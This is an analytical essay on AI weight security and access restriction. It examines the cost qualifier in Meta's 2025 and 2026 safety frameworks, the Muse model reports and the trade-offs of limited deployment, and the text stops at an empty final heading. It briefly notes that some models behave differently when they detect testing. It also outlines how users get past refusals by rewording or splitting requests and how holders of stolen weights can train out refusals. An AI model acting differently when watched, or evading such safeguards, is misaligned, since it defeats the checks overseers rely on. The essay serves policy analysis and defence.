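# Restricting Access to Dangerous AI Models and Securing Their Weights: The "Technically Feasible and Commercially Practicable" Standard

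## Model weights, safety frameworks and risk thresholds

Companies that build the most capable AI models can keep a dangerous one out of the wrong hands mainly by restricting who may use it and by guarding the file that contains it against theft. Many large developers have promised to do both in published documents called safety frameworks. In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to protect a model of the highest risk class against theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". The strength of that promise depends on what a thief gains by taking the file and on how a developer decides that a model is dangerous.

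### Weights

Current AI models are neural networks, which consist of simple processing units arranged in layers and connected to each other. Each connection has a strength, recorded as a number called a weight. Training sets the weights by running the network on billions or trillions of examples. When the network gets one wrong, the training software shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the output. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this process and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. After training, the weights hold what the model has learned, and running the model means doing arithmetic with them.

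Heron is a hypothetical model with 1.6 trillion weights. This size is realistic, since V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has as many. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* called V4-Pro the largest model with publicly available weights when a preview came out in 2026. If each weight takes up one byte, roughly the format DeepSeek uses for the base version of its smaller V4-Flash, Heron is a 1.6-terabyte file that fits on a pocket-sized drive. Copying it takes a little over two minutes on a connection of 100 gigabits per second, the kind that links machines inside a data centre, and about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second.

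A stolen copy of the weights works as well as the original, which stays where it was, so Heron's developer may not notice the theft. The weights are worth more to a thief than anything else the developer owns, according to RAND (2024), an American research organisation. Anyone who wants to build an equal of Heron needs the training data, the computing power and the engineers' improvements to the method. A thief who has the weights needs computers to run them on and the architecture (the plan of how the layers fit together), which may be possible to infer from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a leading model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A competitor could sell access to a stolen model at almost no extra cost, according to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of AI chips, and for many developers the model is the whole product.

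Weights are also easier to defend than a developer's other secrets. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, note that know-how about building models sits in code, messages and people's heads, and that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of it away. Weights are a single large digital object. Terabytes leaving a network are easier to spot than a few pages of notes, and most work with a model does not require anyone to read the whole file. RAND gives this relative ease of defense as one of its reasons for concentrating on weights.

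### Use, fine-tuning and possession

Ordinary users of a model never receive its weights. They send requests through an app or their own software, and the developer's servers run the model and return the answers. If a user asks Heron how to cultivate a dangerous pathogen, its training may lead it to refuse. If the user gets past the refusal by rewording the request, a separate filter may block the answer. The developer can see the attempt in its logs, close the account and fix the weakness for all users at once. These defences do fail. Bengio and colleagues, for example, describe users who get harmful answers by splitting a request into innocent-looking steps. But the developer can still monitor requests and respond. It can also restrict access to users it has chosen and vetted while keeping the weights on its own machines, which is called limited deployment.

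Customers can do more with a model if they can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change its weights and so its behaviour. Some developers sell this as a service in which the customer supplies the examples, the developer runs the training, and the altered weights stay on the developer's servers. A customer could try to weaken Heron's refusals this way, but the developer can inspect the examples, test the result and withdraw it. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) recommended secure fine-tuning for outside testers, who cannot otherwise judge what people would turn a model into once it had spread. It advised against letting those testers download the model unless the developer could be sure that it would not spread from their machines.

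Anyone who has the weights can run Heron on their own or rented computers, without most of the developer's defences. The filters and logs are separate software on the developer's servers, and there is no account to close. The refusals are trained into the weights, so they come with the file, but the new holder can train them out. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, reports that researchers have done this with relatively few examples and without reducing the model's ability. The developer also cannot recall the file. Websites that host models can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real obstacle for casual misusers, but anyone who has already downloaded the file keeps it and can decline later fixes.

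Some developers release their weights deliberately, as DeepSeek does and Meta did with its Llama models. Such open-weight models let poorer institutions build on work they could not afford to do themselves, and let hospitals or law firms keep sensitive data on their own machines. For a model with no dangerous abilities, these benefits may well outweigh the risk. Theft is worse than open release, partly because closed models are on average more capable. A developer that plans an open release can also test beforehand what happens after tampering and remove dangerous material from the training data, while a stolen model may not have had these precautions. Bengio and colleagues report no publicly confirmed case of weight theft as of December 2025, though RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the best of its time. RAND cites press reports about a Meta model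 in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

How much the kind of access matters is hard to put into figures. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, have tried. For each type of attack they multiply the number of attempts in a year (N) by the chance that an attempt succeeds (P) and by the harm that a success does (h). They do this for a world with the model and for one without it, and add up the differences over all types of attack:

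added harm = Σ [(N × P × h) with the model − (N × P × h) without it]

Anterola and colleagues then multiply the sum by an exposure factor for the form of release. The factor is 1 for a public service and less than 1 for access limited to vetted users. It can be more than 1 for open weights, because holders can copy the model, retrain it and build it into automatic tools. If Heron as a public service added $100 million of expected harm a year, a factor of 0.2 for vetted users would reduce that to $20 million, and a factor of 3 for open weights would raise it to $300 million. The form of release could therefore matter more than a fairly large change in the model's abilities. The two factors in this example are made up. Anterola and colleagues also chose theirs for illustration, and they say that the evidence is weakest for this part of the calculation. A single factor also works badly for theft,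 because the risk depends on what the thief does with the model. A thief who posts Heron on the internet creates the same situation as an open release, whereas an intelligence service that keeps its copy to itself adds only one user, though that user may be more dangerous than all the others.

### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

A safety framework is a developer's published account of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The research non-profit METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. A month later, the UK government described the practice in general terms, shortly before it hosted the first international summit on AI safety. Developers would set in advance the level of risk at which they would act, commit to particular protections at that level, and prepare to pause if those protections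 were missing. The government also noted that some models may be dangerous to possess, even if nobody outside the company uses them, because the developer may be unable to keep the weights secure. Such a model has to be protected during training.

Frameworks became an international expectation at the next summit, in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) announced that sixteen companies, including Meta, had agreed on 21 May 2024 to a set of voluntary commitments. Under the full text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company must publish a framework by the following summit, which took place in France in February 2025. The framework must set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. It must also explain how the company will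 keep risks below those thresholds, including by "robust security controls for unreleased model weights". If no measures can do that, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". That sentence makes no exception for difficulty or expense, but the text allows companies to change their approach as the science develops if they explain the change publicly.

Four more companies joined later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty had still published no framework by November 2025. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), eleven of the twelve published frameworks contain measures to secure weights, nine name conditions for halting deployment, and eight name conditions for halting development. But the November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025)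 cites a study of how well companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments, in which the commitment to secure weights scored lowest.

### From a test result to a measure

Most frameworks are conditional promises that if a model turns out to have a certain ability, the developer will apply certain protections. The level of danger that triggers the protections is a risk threshold. Developers start from a threat model, a plausible account of how someone could do severe harm with the system. For Heron, suppose that person has some basic scientific training and wants to produce a known pathogen. OpenAI's framework, as quoted by METR, has a threshold of this kind. A model counts as "High" in biology if it gives such a novice meaningful help towards a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.

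Heron's developer now tests the model by asking it expert questions, having biologists try to get as much dangerous help from it as they can, and running a trial in which some novices plan a laboratory procedure with Heron and others with only a search engine. If eleven of twenty succeed with Heron and three of twenty without it, somebody at the company has to decide whether that is "meaningful" help. The UK government advised wording thresholds so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed them. It conceded that no set of tests was likely to catch every risk, and suggested setting the trigger deliberately low. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a dangerous ability could therefore be missed before release. In 2025 several developers applied their stronger protections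 without having shown that a model had crossed a threshold, because they could not rule it out.

If the company decides that Heron has crossed the threshold, it protects the weights, for example by cutting the number of employees who can access them, and controls use through stricter filters, closer monitoring or a restriction to vetted users. It then assesses the remaining risk and decides whether to go ahead. OpenAI's framework also has a higher threshold, "Critical", for abilities that open up a new kind of threat. At that level, it requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company intends to release the model.

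The same test result can lead to different measures at different companies. Suppose Heron can also carry out a whole cyberattack by itself against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI would rate it "High" for that ability alone. Google DeepMind's threshold, as Anterola and colleagues read it, depends on whether the model adds expected harm on a severe scale, so the company could conclude from the same evidence that Heron does not meet it. Anthropic dropped cyberattacks from its thresholds in February 2026 but continued to test for them.

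Suppose that Heron reaches the highest threshold, where its developer's framework calls for protection against any thief, and the security team reports that it cannot provide this. This could well happen, because RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable attackers, the best-resourced states, and that the necessary measures might take five years to develop and put in place. Bengio and colleagues likewise expect that securing buildings and the hardware supply would take years, and add that companies lack the secret intelligence about attackers that governments have. However, most of RAND's urgent recommendations, which are less demanding, looked feasible within about a year for a company willing to prioritize and pay for them.

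The Seoul text makes protection a condition for proceeding, so it would have Heron's developer stop developing and deploying the model if it cannot bring the risk below the threshold. Meta's wording resembles a promise of effort, which a company can keep by doing what it reasonably can, even if a capable thief would still succeed. This also had a precedent in the UK government's 2023 document, which mentioned reducing a risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" among possible tests for accepting it. It is less clear what a developer owes when full protection is impossible or very expensive. The answer may differ between the two cases, because a company that could pay for protection and prefers not to is in a different position from one that cannot buy it at any price.

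## The clause in Meta's framework, 2025 and 2026

Meta (2025) published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, the month the frameworks promised at Seoul were due. A second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, replaced it on 7 April 2026. Both start from a list of threat scenarios, such as a small group with modest skills carrying out the laboratory work for a biological weapon. Meta assigns each model to one of three risk thresholds based on how much it would help with any of these scenarios, and a table lists the consequences. "Mitigations" are measures that make a model safer to use, such as refusals and filters.

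| Threshold | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | **When:** the model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned deployment. **Measure:** stop development. **Security:** access for a small number of experts, plus protection against theft, with the qualifier. | **When:** further development could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce the risk. **Measure:** develop with mitigations. **Security:** heightened controls on access to the weights, with the qualifier. |
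| High | **When:** the model gives significant help towards a scenario but does not enable it. **Measure:** do not release. **Security:** access for a core research team, plus protection against theft, without the qualifier. | **When:** deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario. **Measure:** deploy with mitigations. **Security:** heightened access controls plus protection against theft, without the qualifier. |
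| Moderate (2026: moderate or lower) | **When:** no significant help. **Measure:** release. **Security:** depends on the form of release. | **When:** no substantial contribution. **Measure:** deploy. **Security:** depends on the form of deployment. |

### From stopping to continuing with mitigations

Suppose Meta had built Heron and rated it critical in 2025. Meta would have paused development while staff checked whether an attacker would still face any other obstacle to causing the catastrophe. If they found one, Meta would have added it to the framework as a new scenario and assessed Heron again, and Heron could have dropped to the high threshold. If they found none, development would have stayed paused until Meta had adequate mitigations.

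Under the 2026 table, Meta can continue developing a critical Heron if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and can deploy it once mitigations bring the risk down to moderate or lower. In the 2025 introduction, Meta wrote that it would "stop development and implement the measures" in the table if it could not make a critical model safe. In 2026 Meta kept the reference to implementing the measures but removed the reference to stopping development.

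The 2026 version also covers more models. A model "uniquely enables" a scenario only if the scenario would not happen without it, but to "substantially contribute" it need only be a material factor. Meta also added loss of control over AI systems as a risk domain. The target in the cyberattack scenario now has defences typical of its kind, whereas in 2025 it was a fully patched network with state-of-the-art defences. More models should therefore reach the high and critical thresholds, but Meta will have to stop fewer of them at that point.

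The same revision removed the limits restricting access to a small number of experts and to the core research team. Meta's change log records the move from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" but omits the removal of these two limits, which readers can find only by comparing the tables. The limits were vague. Meta gave no number and did not explain whether the experts worked for the company or whether "access" meant handling the weights or merely using the model. Still, an auditor can count the names on an access list and question whether 300 people is a small number. "Heightened access controls" are harder to check because Meta does not give the level from which it raises them. The 2026 wording is clearer in one respect, because it expressly applies the controls to the weights.

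Meta has committed to updating the framework at least every twelve months, so a third version is due by April 2027. In July 2026 it was still assessing models under version 2.

### Weaker wording at the higher threshold

In both versions, Meta promises protection against theft at the high threshold without mentioning feasibility or cost. The qualifier appears only at the critical threshold, where a theft would do the most harm. The 2026 table also lists access controls and "security protections" for a high model, but only access controls for a critical one. Meta probably does not intend to guard its most dangerous model less carefully, since the change log describes security as "commensurate with the threshold" and a critical model would normally meet the conditions for a high one too. But Meta does not state that a critical model also gets the protections listed for a high one.

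Neither version explains the difference, so any explanation is an inference. The most charitable one is that Meta was thinking of stronger attackers. A critical model would attract the best-resourced states, and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet keep them out. Meta might therefore have expected to break an unqualified promise at this threshold. This is plausible, since Meta took state attackers into account in both versions. However, a state might well want a model at the high threshold too, and the promise for those models has no such exception.

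Alternatively, Meta may never have meant the promise at the high threshold as a guarantee. "Security protections to prevent hacking" can mean protections that aim to prevent hacking, whether or not they succeed. The qualifier would then be extra legal caution at the threshold where a failure would be most embarrassing and expensive. A drafting error is less likely, because Meta rewrote both cells in 2026 and kept the difference.

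Meta may have included "commercially practicable" in 2025 because it didn't want to commit to unlimited spending on guarding a critical model, which it was then supposed to stop developing and which would earn nothing. But such a model is also cheap to guard, since few people need access to it and it can stay offline. This explanation fits version 2 even less well, because Meta can continue to develop a critical model and eventually sell access to it.

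### How far the qualifier reaches

In the 2025 sentence, access "is strictly limited to a small number of experts", alongside security protections against hacking and exfiltration, and the qualifier comes at the end. It could apply to everything before it or only to the security protections. The narrower reading is more natural because the protections are next to the qualifier, and "strictly" would be a strange word for a limit that Meta could relax when it became expensive. Keeping an access list short is also not technically difficult. On this reading, Meta committed to limiting access to a few experts regardless of cost, and in 2026 it removed the only unconditional part of the security clause.

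The 2026 clause is structured differently. Under it, Meta will "initiate protocols for heightened access controls to model weights" to prevent tampering or exfiltration, as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. The qualifier most naturally applies to "prevent", so Meta must start the protocols in any case, but they have to succeed only as far as is feasible and practicable. It could also apply to "initiate", in which case Meta need not start a protocol it considers too expensive. The two readings may not differ much in practice, because a company that must start some protocol but can choose how demanding it is has not committed to much.

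"Insofar as" makes the duty a matter of degree. If Meta can protect Heron against criminals but not against a foreign intelligence service, it must still protect it against criminals. The wording "if technically feasible" could have released Meta from the whole duty.

The word "and" narrows the promise. Meta owes a measure only if the measure is both feasible and practicable, so failing either test is an excuse. (If passing one test were enough, the sentence would need "or".) Suppose Heron's security team proposes three measures:

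- The team could cut the number of employees who can read the weights from 400 to 20. This is feasible and not very expensive, so Meta owes it.
- It could check every chip in the data centre for hidden tampering by a state. If nobody can do this reliably, Meta does not owe it.
- It could keep Heron on machines with no outside connection. This is feasible, but Meta could not then sell access to Heron over the internet and might call the measure commercially impracticable.

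The wording matters most for the disconnected machines. If the sentence had ended at "feasible", Meta would have had to disconnect Heron. "Technically feasible" adds little, because a measure that nobody can carry out is not commercially practicable either. Almost any dispute over the clause would therefore be about cost.

### Who decides, and by what measure

Neither version names the person who judges whether a measure is feasible or practicable. In 2025 Meta left decisions on release to an unnamed "leadership team". In version 2 the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk threshold, and either of them can approve deployment. One or both also oversee the access protocols for a critical model, so presumably they make the judgement about cost as well.

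The Chief AI Officer supervises the Director and also promotes Meta's models in public. Alexandr Wang, who holds the post, told Bloomberg that Meta's newest model matched ChatGPT and Claude on coding and on financial and legal work (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). An executive with a strong interest in releasing a competitive model would thus help decide how much Meta may spend on protecting it. Meta has some checks on this, all of them internal. A governance team reviews the company's risk practices, the board oversees compliance, and employees can report breaches confidentially with protection against retaliation.

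In the glossary at the end of both versions, Meta defines "uniquely enabling", "residual risk" and many other terms, but not "technically feasible" or "commercially practicable". "Technically feasible" could cover only what Meta can do today, or also what it could do after a year of building. "Commercially practicable" could depend on the price of equipment alone, or also on lost sales and slower research. Meta also sets no budget for the protections and names no attacker they should stop. It does not promise to announce when it has relied on the qualifier, so outsiders might never learn that it had ruled out a measure as infeasible or impracticable.

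### Strict access limits and active development

One passage in version 2 may explain why the limit to a small number of experts disappeared. In it, Meta argues that the security measures a critical model needs, including "strictly scoping down access to model weights", are "functionally incompatible with continued active ..." because development requires a broader team to work with the model. To continue training Heron, for example, engineers have to restart failed runs, compare intermediate copies and adjust the training data. Other staff fine-tune copies to find out what Heron could do without its refusals. If only twenty people can access the weights, much of this work slows down or stops.

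Meta may be overstating the conflict. An engineer can start a training run or test a copy of the model through software that doesn't expose the weights, so a large team could in principle work on Heron while very few people could copy it. But that software takes time to build, and some debugging probably needs more direct access to the weights.

Meta concludes from the conflict that it will continue to develop a critical model only after it has completed its risk assessments and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. This condition is stricter than the "acceptable levels" in the table and omits the qualifier. The two passages are compatible if Meta first restricts access to a critical model, builds the safeguards while few people have access, and then reopens the model to the wider team. "Develop with mitigations" would then include a pause that isn't stated in the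 label.

On a less reassuring interpretation, if strict access limits would halt development, Meta could call them commercially impracticable and choose milder ones. The condition on development is the best argument against this. Meta's description of critical chemical and biological risk includes scenarios in which someone steals the weights. If thieves could easily take Heron, its risk would hardly be moderate, and development would have to wait however much the protection cost. The qualifier would then do little harm. But the officers who judge what is practicable also judge when the risk has become moderate, so this safeguard depends on the quality of their assessment.

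### The Muse models

Meta first applied version 2 of the framework to Muse Spark, a model it announced in *Introducing Muse Spark* on 8 April 2026, one day after the date on the framework. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published on 28 April, put the model at the high threshold for chemical and biological risk before mitigations. Muse Spark scored well above human experts on some tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, and Meta could not rule out that an unprotected version would contribute substantially to a threat scenario.

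Meta then added refusals, monitoring and measures to deter persistent misuse. After that, it rated the remaining risk moderate or lower and released the model in its Meta AI chatbot. On BioTIER, a set of requests that could support the development of biological weapons, the chatbot refused or gave a safe answer 98% of the time. The framework gives 80% as an example of an acceptable result. Meta postponed a full assessment of whether Muse Spark could help experts develop novel biological weapons, although it thought those risks might be similar.

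The 2025 table listed "Do not release" for the high threshold. Muse Spark might not have reached that threshold, since the test was then "significant uplift", which is not quite the same as a substantial contribution. Meta also planned in 2025 to reduce the risk of high-risk models to moderate, which might have allowed it to release them afterwards. But in the change log, Meta presents permission to proceed with mitigations at every threshold as new.

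Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (9 July 2026) added cyberattacks as a second area of concern. The updated model remained high for chemical and biological risk, and Meta could no longer rule out the high threshold for cyberattacks, though one passage states more firmly that the model's abilities are commensurate with that threshold. On Cybench, a collection of hacking challenges, Muse Spark 1.1 solved 92.9% at the first attempt, against 65.4% for its predecessor, but it scored only 0.5% on the harder CyScenarioBench. Meta also began offering the model to outside developers, who could connect it to their own tools. Meta again rated the risk after mitigations moderate or lower.

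Two other models had similar results. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* could not rule out that the model posed high chemical and biological risk without safeguards. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the same for Muse Wonder, which Wang compared with ChatGPT and Claude. Meta assessed both models' risk with safeguards as moderate or lower.

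Meta rated none of these four models critical, so the qualifier did not apply to them. A model's rating before mitigations determines its security measures. Meta therefore had to provide heightened access controls and protection against theft for Muse Spark, with no exception for cost.

### The five security pillars

Meta promises in version 2 that each report on a model will include an overview of how it protects the weights. In the Muse Spark report this overview takes up less than a page and consists of five "pillars":

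- **Inventory:** Meta keeps a central list of model weights and their locations, and looks for copies that are missing from it.
- **Sensitivity scores:** It scores each saved copy of a model and applies stricter controls to copies with higher scores.
- **Access control:** It limits who can read or change the weights, with several layers of defence.
- **Detection and response:** A central team watches for unauthorised access, tampering and theft, and investigates incidents.
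- **Threat intelligence:** Other staff study likely attackers, and Meta uses what they learn to improve its defences.

These practices are sensible, and a company without an inventory could hardly protect its weights. But the description would fit a weak security programme as well as a strong one. Meta does not say how many people can read Muse Spark's weights or what kind of attacker it expects to stop, and it mentions no attempt by outside testers to steal them. The sensitivity scores may be how Meta implements "heightened access controls", but it does not give Muse Spark's score or describe what it tightened after rating the model high. The report on Muse Spark 1.1 has two sentences on the subject and refers back to the same pillars, even though the model had become considerably better at hacking.

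Meta has a reason to be brief, since a detailed plan of its defences would help a thief. It gives a similar reason for not disclosing some of its safeguards against biological misuse. But it could disclose how many people have access, or the class of attacker it plans for, without helping a thief much.

The missing details matter because Muse Spark's moderate rating depends on the weights staying secret. Meta did not test the effects of malicious fine-tuning because it assumed "a user without access to model weights". That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot, but someone who stole the weights could remove the refusals and avoid the monitoring, and would then have roughly the unprotected model that Meta had rated high.

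### From open to closed release

Weight security was less important to Meta's business when it wrote the qualifier. The company was known for its open-weight Llama models, and in the 2025 framework it stated that it intended "to continue to openly release models". Openly released weights don't need protection from theft, so the security clause mattered mainly for models that were not yet released or were too dangerous to release. In version 2, Meta still praises openness and allows for the release of weights, but it has dropped the statement of intent.

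Meta's strongest models have since stayed closed. Meta released Muse Spark only inside its chatbot, and it offers Muse Wonder through an interface for developers and through Muse Code, its coding product (*Muse Wonder*, 2026). According to Constantin, Meta keeps the flagship closed and publishes the weights of a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model made by distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). A copy of the model card for the smaller model, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, lists its chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. As of 12 October 2026, Meta had not announced whether it would ever publish Muse Wonder's weights.

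Now that Meta's flagship model is closed, the company has its own commercial reason to prevent theft, because a rival with a copy could undercut its prices. Expensive protection is therefore easier to justify as "commercially practicable" than it was when Meta gave its best models away.

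## Why limit a dangerous model to a small group of experts

Meta never explained why it set a limit of a "small number of experts", but such a limit can serve two purposes. Restricting who can copy the weights leaves a thief fewer people to bribe or trick, and restricting who can use the model leaves fewer people able to misuse it. How much each restriction helps depends on who still gets access.

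### From a named few to anyone with a copy

A developer can open a model to wider and wider groups. In the table, each group includes the ones above it.

| Who has access | What the limit protects against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A named few inside the company | Careless or dishonest colleagues, and thieves who steal a colleague's password | Someone on the list sells out or gives in to a threat, an outsider breaks into the network, or the model itself misbehaves |
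| The research team | Leaks from other departments, such as sales | The same, with more people to bribe or trick |
| All staff | Misuse by outsiders | One resentful employee or one stolen laptop is enough |
| Vetted outside partners | Misuse by strangers | A partner's employee or contractor shares a login, or an intruder gets in through the partner's network |
| Paying customers | Retraining the model to remove its refusals | Users give false names, get past the filters or collect answers for distillation |
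| Anyone with the weights | Nothing that the developer can enforce | Holders remove the refusals and pass on copies |

The number of people allowed to use a model can differ greatly from the number allowed to handle its weights. Millions of people could use Heron while twenty engineers can read the file containing its weights.

The risk also depends on how much access each tester gets. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study for the British defence think tank RUSI, sorts outside testers' access into levels, from sending requests and reading the answers to inspecting the weights and training data. Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change the weights the riskiest kind of access, because someone could use it to remove safety training or plant hidden behaviour. But they find some risk at every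 level, since even a person who can only send requests can look for ways around the model's refusals.

Developers can also vary what a model will do for each group. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. In OpenAI's example, the standard model refuses to write an exploit (code that uses a software flaw to break in) for a published flaw. The version for verified defenders writes the exploit but refuses to try it on a live system. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, the version for a smaller group, does both. OpenAI trained GPT‑5.5‑Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable.

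### The argument for restriction

Suppose Heron can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write exploits for them. The argument for giving it only to a few vetted people at first has five premises:

1. Heron gives attackers serious help.
2. Attackers can get past the safeguards on a public version.
3. The developer can watch a small, vetted group.
4. Defenders gain from having Heron first.
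5. The developer can widen access later but cannot take it back.

The danger from attackers and the weakness of safeguards are reasons to keep Heron from the public, but they would equally justify keeping it from everyone. The case for letting anyone outside the company use it depends on how much defenders would benefit and how well the developer can monitor them.

There is fairly good evidence that models help attackers. Bengio and colleagues cite analyses by AI companies that found criminals and state-linked groups using AI tools in real cyberattacks. Hurel and colleagues describe a criminal who used Anthropic's coding tool to automate password theft and break-ins, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations. But restricting Heron achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, made this argument about Anthropic's model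 Fable 5 in June 2026, after a US government order had led the company to withdraw it. According to Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), he had reviewed an analysis of Fable and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones.

Heron's developer can check whether this is true of Heron by running the same tests on the best public models. Meta's "uniquely enable" test for a critical model already required such a comparison. If rivals are a few months behind, restriction gives defenders a few months, which are worth having if they use them. Restriction is much harder to justify once an equally capable model is public.

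Safeguards are weak partly because an attacker can try many times. Muse Spark's chatbot had a 2% failure rate in Meta's biological test. If every rewording of a request had an independent 2% chance of getting through, someone who tried a hundred rewordings would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and the developer may close the account long before the hundredth, but a persistent attacker can open another.

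Stricter filters can also block legitimate work, because attackers and defenders can make the same request. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives this overlap as the reason the company's public models block most cybersecurity work. A developer that knows who is asking has information that the request does not contain.

On the other hand, wide release is a good way to find weaknesses in safeguards. Millions of users try things that no test team would think of, and each fix protects everybody. Twenty trusted people may teach Heron's developer very little about how strangers would attack the model. This is a strong argument when a single failure does limited harm, but it is much weaker for a model that could enable a catastrophe, because the developer might learn of the weakness from the catastrophe. The developer can also recover some of what it would have learned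 from the public by hiring outsiders to attack the safeguards before a release.

A small group is easier to watch because it produces fewer records and the developer knows what each member is supposed to be doing. If a team approved to test power-grid software starts asking about bank transfers, the developer can ask why. But small groups tend to grow. Anthropic limited its model Mythos to about 40 companies in April 2026, and a few members of a private online chat reportedly gained access on the day of the announcement, partly through a contractor. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, quotes David Lindner, a security executive at another company, who thought that thousands of people at those 40 companies probably had access and that a leak was "bound to happen".

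Developers can respond by limiting the number of people rather than the number of companies. Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* currently sets limits of 75 and 25 users per organisation for the two most permissive kinds of access. The total still grows with every organisation that Anthropic admits. Monitoring can also conflict with users' need for secrecy, since a bank that tests its defences may not want an AI company to hold a record of the weaknesses it finds. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data, but it waives this for organisations that already have an exemption for its strongest models. Anthropic will then have less information if an employee of one of these organisations misuses the model.

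Defenders benefit from using a model first because attackers can't use a flaw that defenders have already repaired. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, calls the present a "defender's window", a limited time to strengthen protections before advanced offensive abilities become widely available. Mozilla, for example, used Mythos to find and patch 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. But experts now regard repairing flaws, rather than finding them, as the bottleneck, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. If Heron finds 10,000 flaws in a month and programmers can fix only 500, a stolen list of the other 9,500 would help attackers.

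The developer can reduce this problem by choosing defenders who can make repairs. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving defenders better access to AI than attackers have, puts "keystone defenders" first, meaning organisations such as operating system makers, whose repairs protect everyone who uses their products. The head start has to last until customers have installed the repair, and installation may take much longer than writing it. The benefit to defenders is also less certain in biology, because a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software patch, which can sometimes be ready in days. If Heron's main danger is biological, the argument for a short list rests more on keeping attackers out.

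A developer can withdraw access to a model that runs on its own servers. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Anthropic took Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 offline in June 2026, days after unveiling them. But a developer cannot recover a copy of the weights, or anything that users obtained while they had access, such as exploits, laboratory instructions or answers for distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that DeepSeek might have used large numbers of automated requests to distil OpenAI's models, and closing the accounts afterwards would not have undone that. This is a good reason to start with a small group, though it applies much more strongly to releasing weights than to admitting another hundred users to a hosted service.

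Wider access later is not guaranteed either. OpenAI expects to broaden access as its ways of verifying users and detecting misuse improve, but it gives no date. A developer that wanted to keep a profitable arrangement with a few partners could keep saying its monitoring was not good enough yet.

### How much a short list reduces the risk of a leak

A simple calculation shows why the number of people matters. Suppose each person with access to Heron's weights has a 0.1% chance of leaking them in a given year, and that these chances are independent. This figure is invented, as are the others in this example. If p is the chance for one person and n is the number of people, then

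chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

By this calculation, the cut from 400 people to 20 that Heron's security team proposed would reduce the annual risk from about 33% to 2%. Giving access to fifty people at each of forty partner companies, 2,000 in total, would bring it to about 86% if each of them could copy the file.

Partners in a limited deployment usually can't leak the model's weights, because they don't receive them. They can still share a login or pass on a dangerous answer, though the developer can at least cancel the login. Keeping the list of people with access short is therefore more valuable for protecting the weights than for controlling ordinary use.

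The calculation also leaves out thieves who need no help from anyone on the list. If there is a 5% yearly chance that somebody breaks into the network and copies Heron, the total risk with 20 people rises from 2% to about 7%, and halving the list to ten people only reduces it to about 6%. The developer would then do better to spend its effort on securing the network than on shortening the list. With 2,000 people, the chance of a break-in hardly changes the total, because most of the risk comes from the people on the list.

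Attackers also don't choose people at random. Suppose that one person in a hundred would give in to a bribe or a threat, and that a foreign intelligence service is patient enough to find that person. A group of 20 has about an 18% chance of including at least one, nine times the risk in the first calculation. A group of 2,000 would almost certainly include several. A short list is still much safer, but if attackers learn who is on it, they know whom to study. *Asymmetry by Design* warns that defenders who receive a restricted model become valuable targets for this reason.

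The chances are also not independent. If all twenty people use the same faulty login system, one flaw exposes all of them. A manager who tolerates shortcuts can likewise expose a whole team.

Nobody knows the yearly chance of insider theft at an AI company, and it surely varies with pay, morale and supervision. But such theft does happen. According to Hurel and colleagues, US prosecutors have charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI training data centres. The published details do not show whether anyone was able to copy a model as a result.

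### Who counts as an expert

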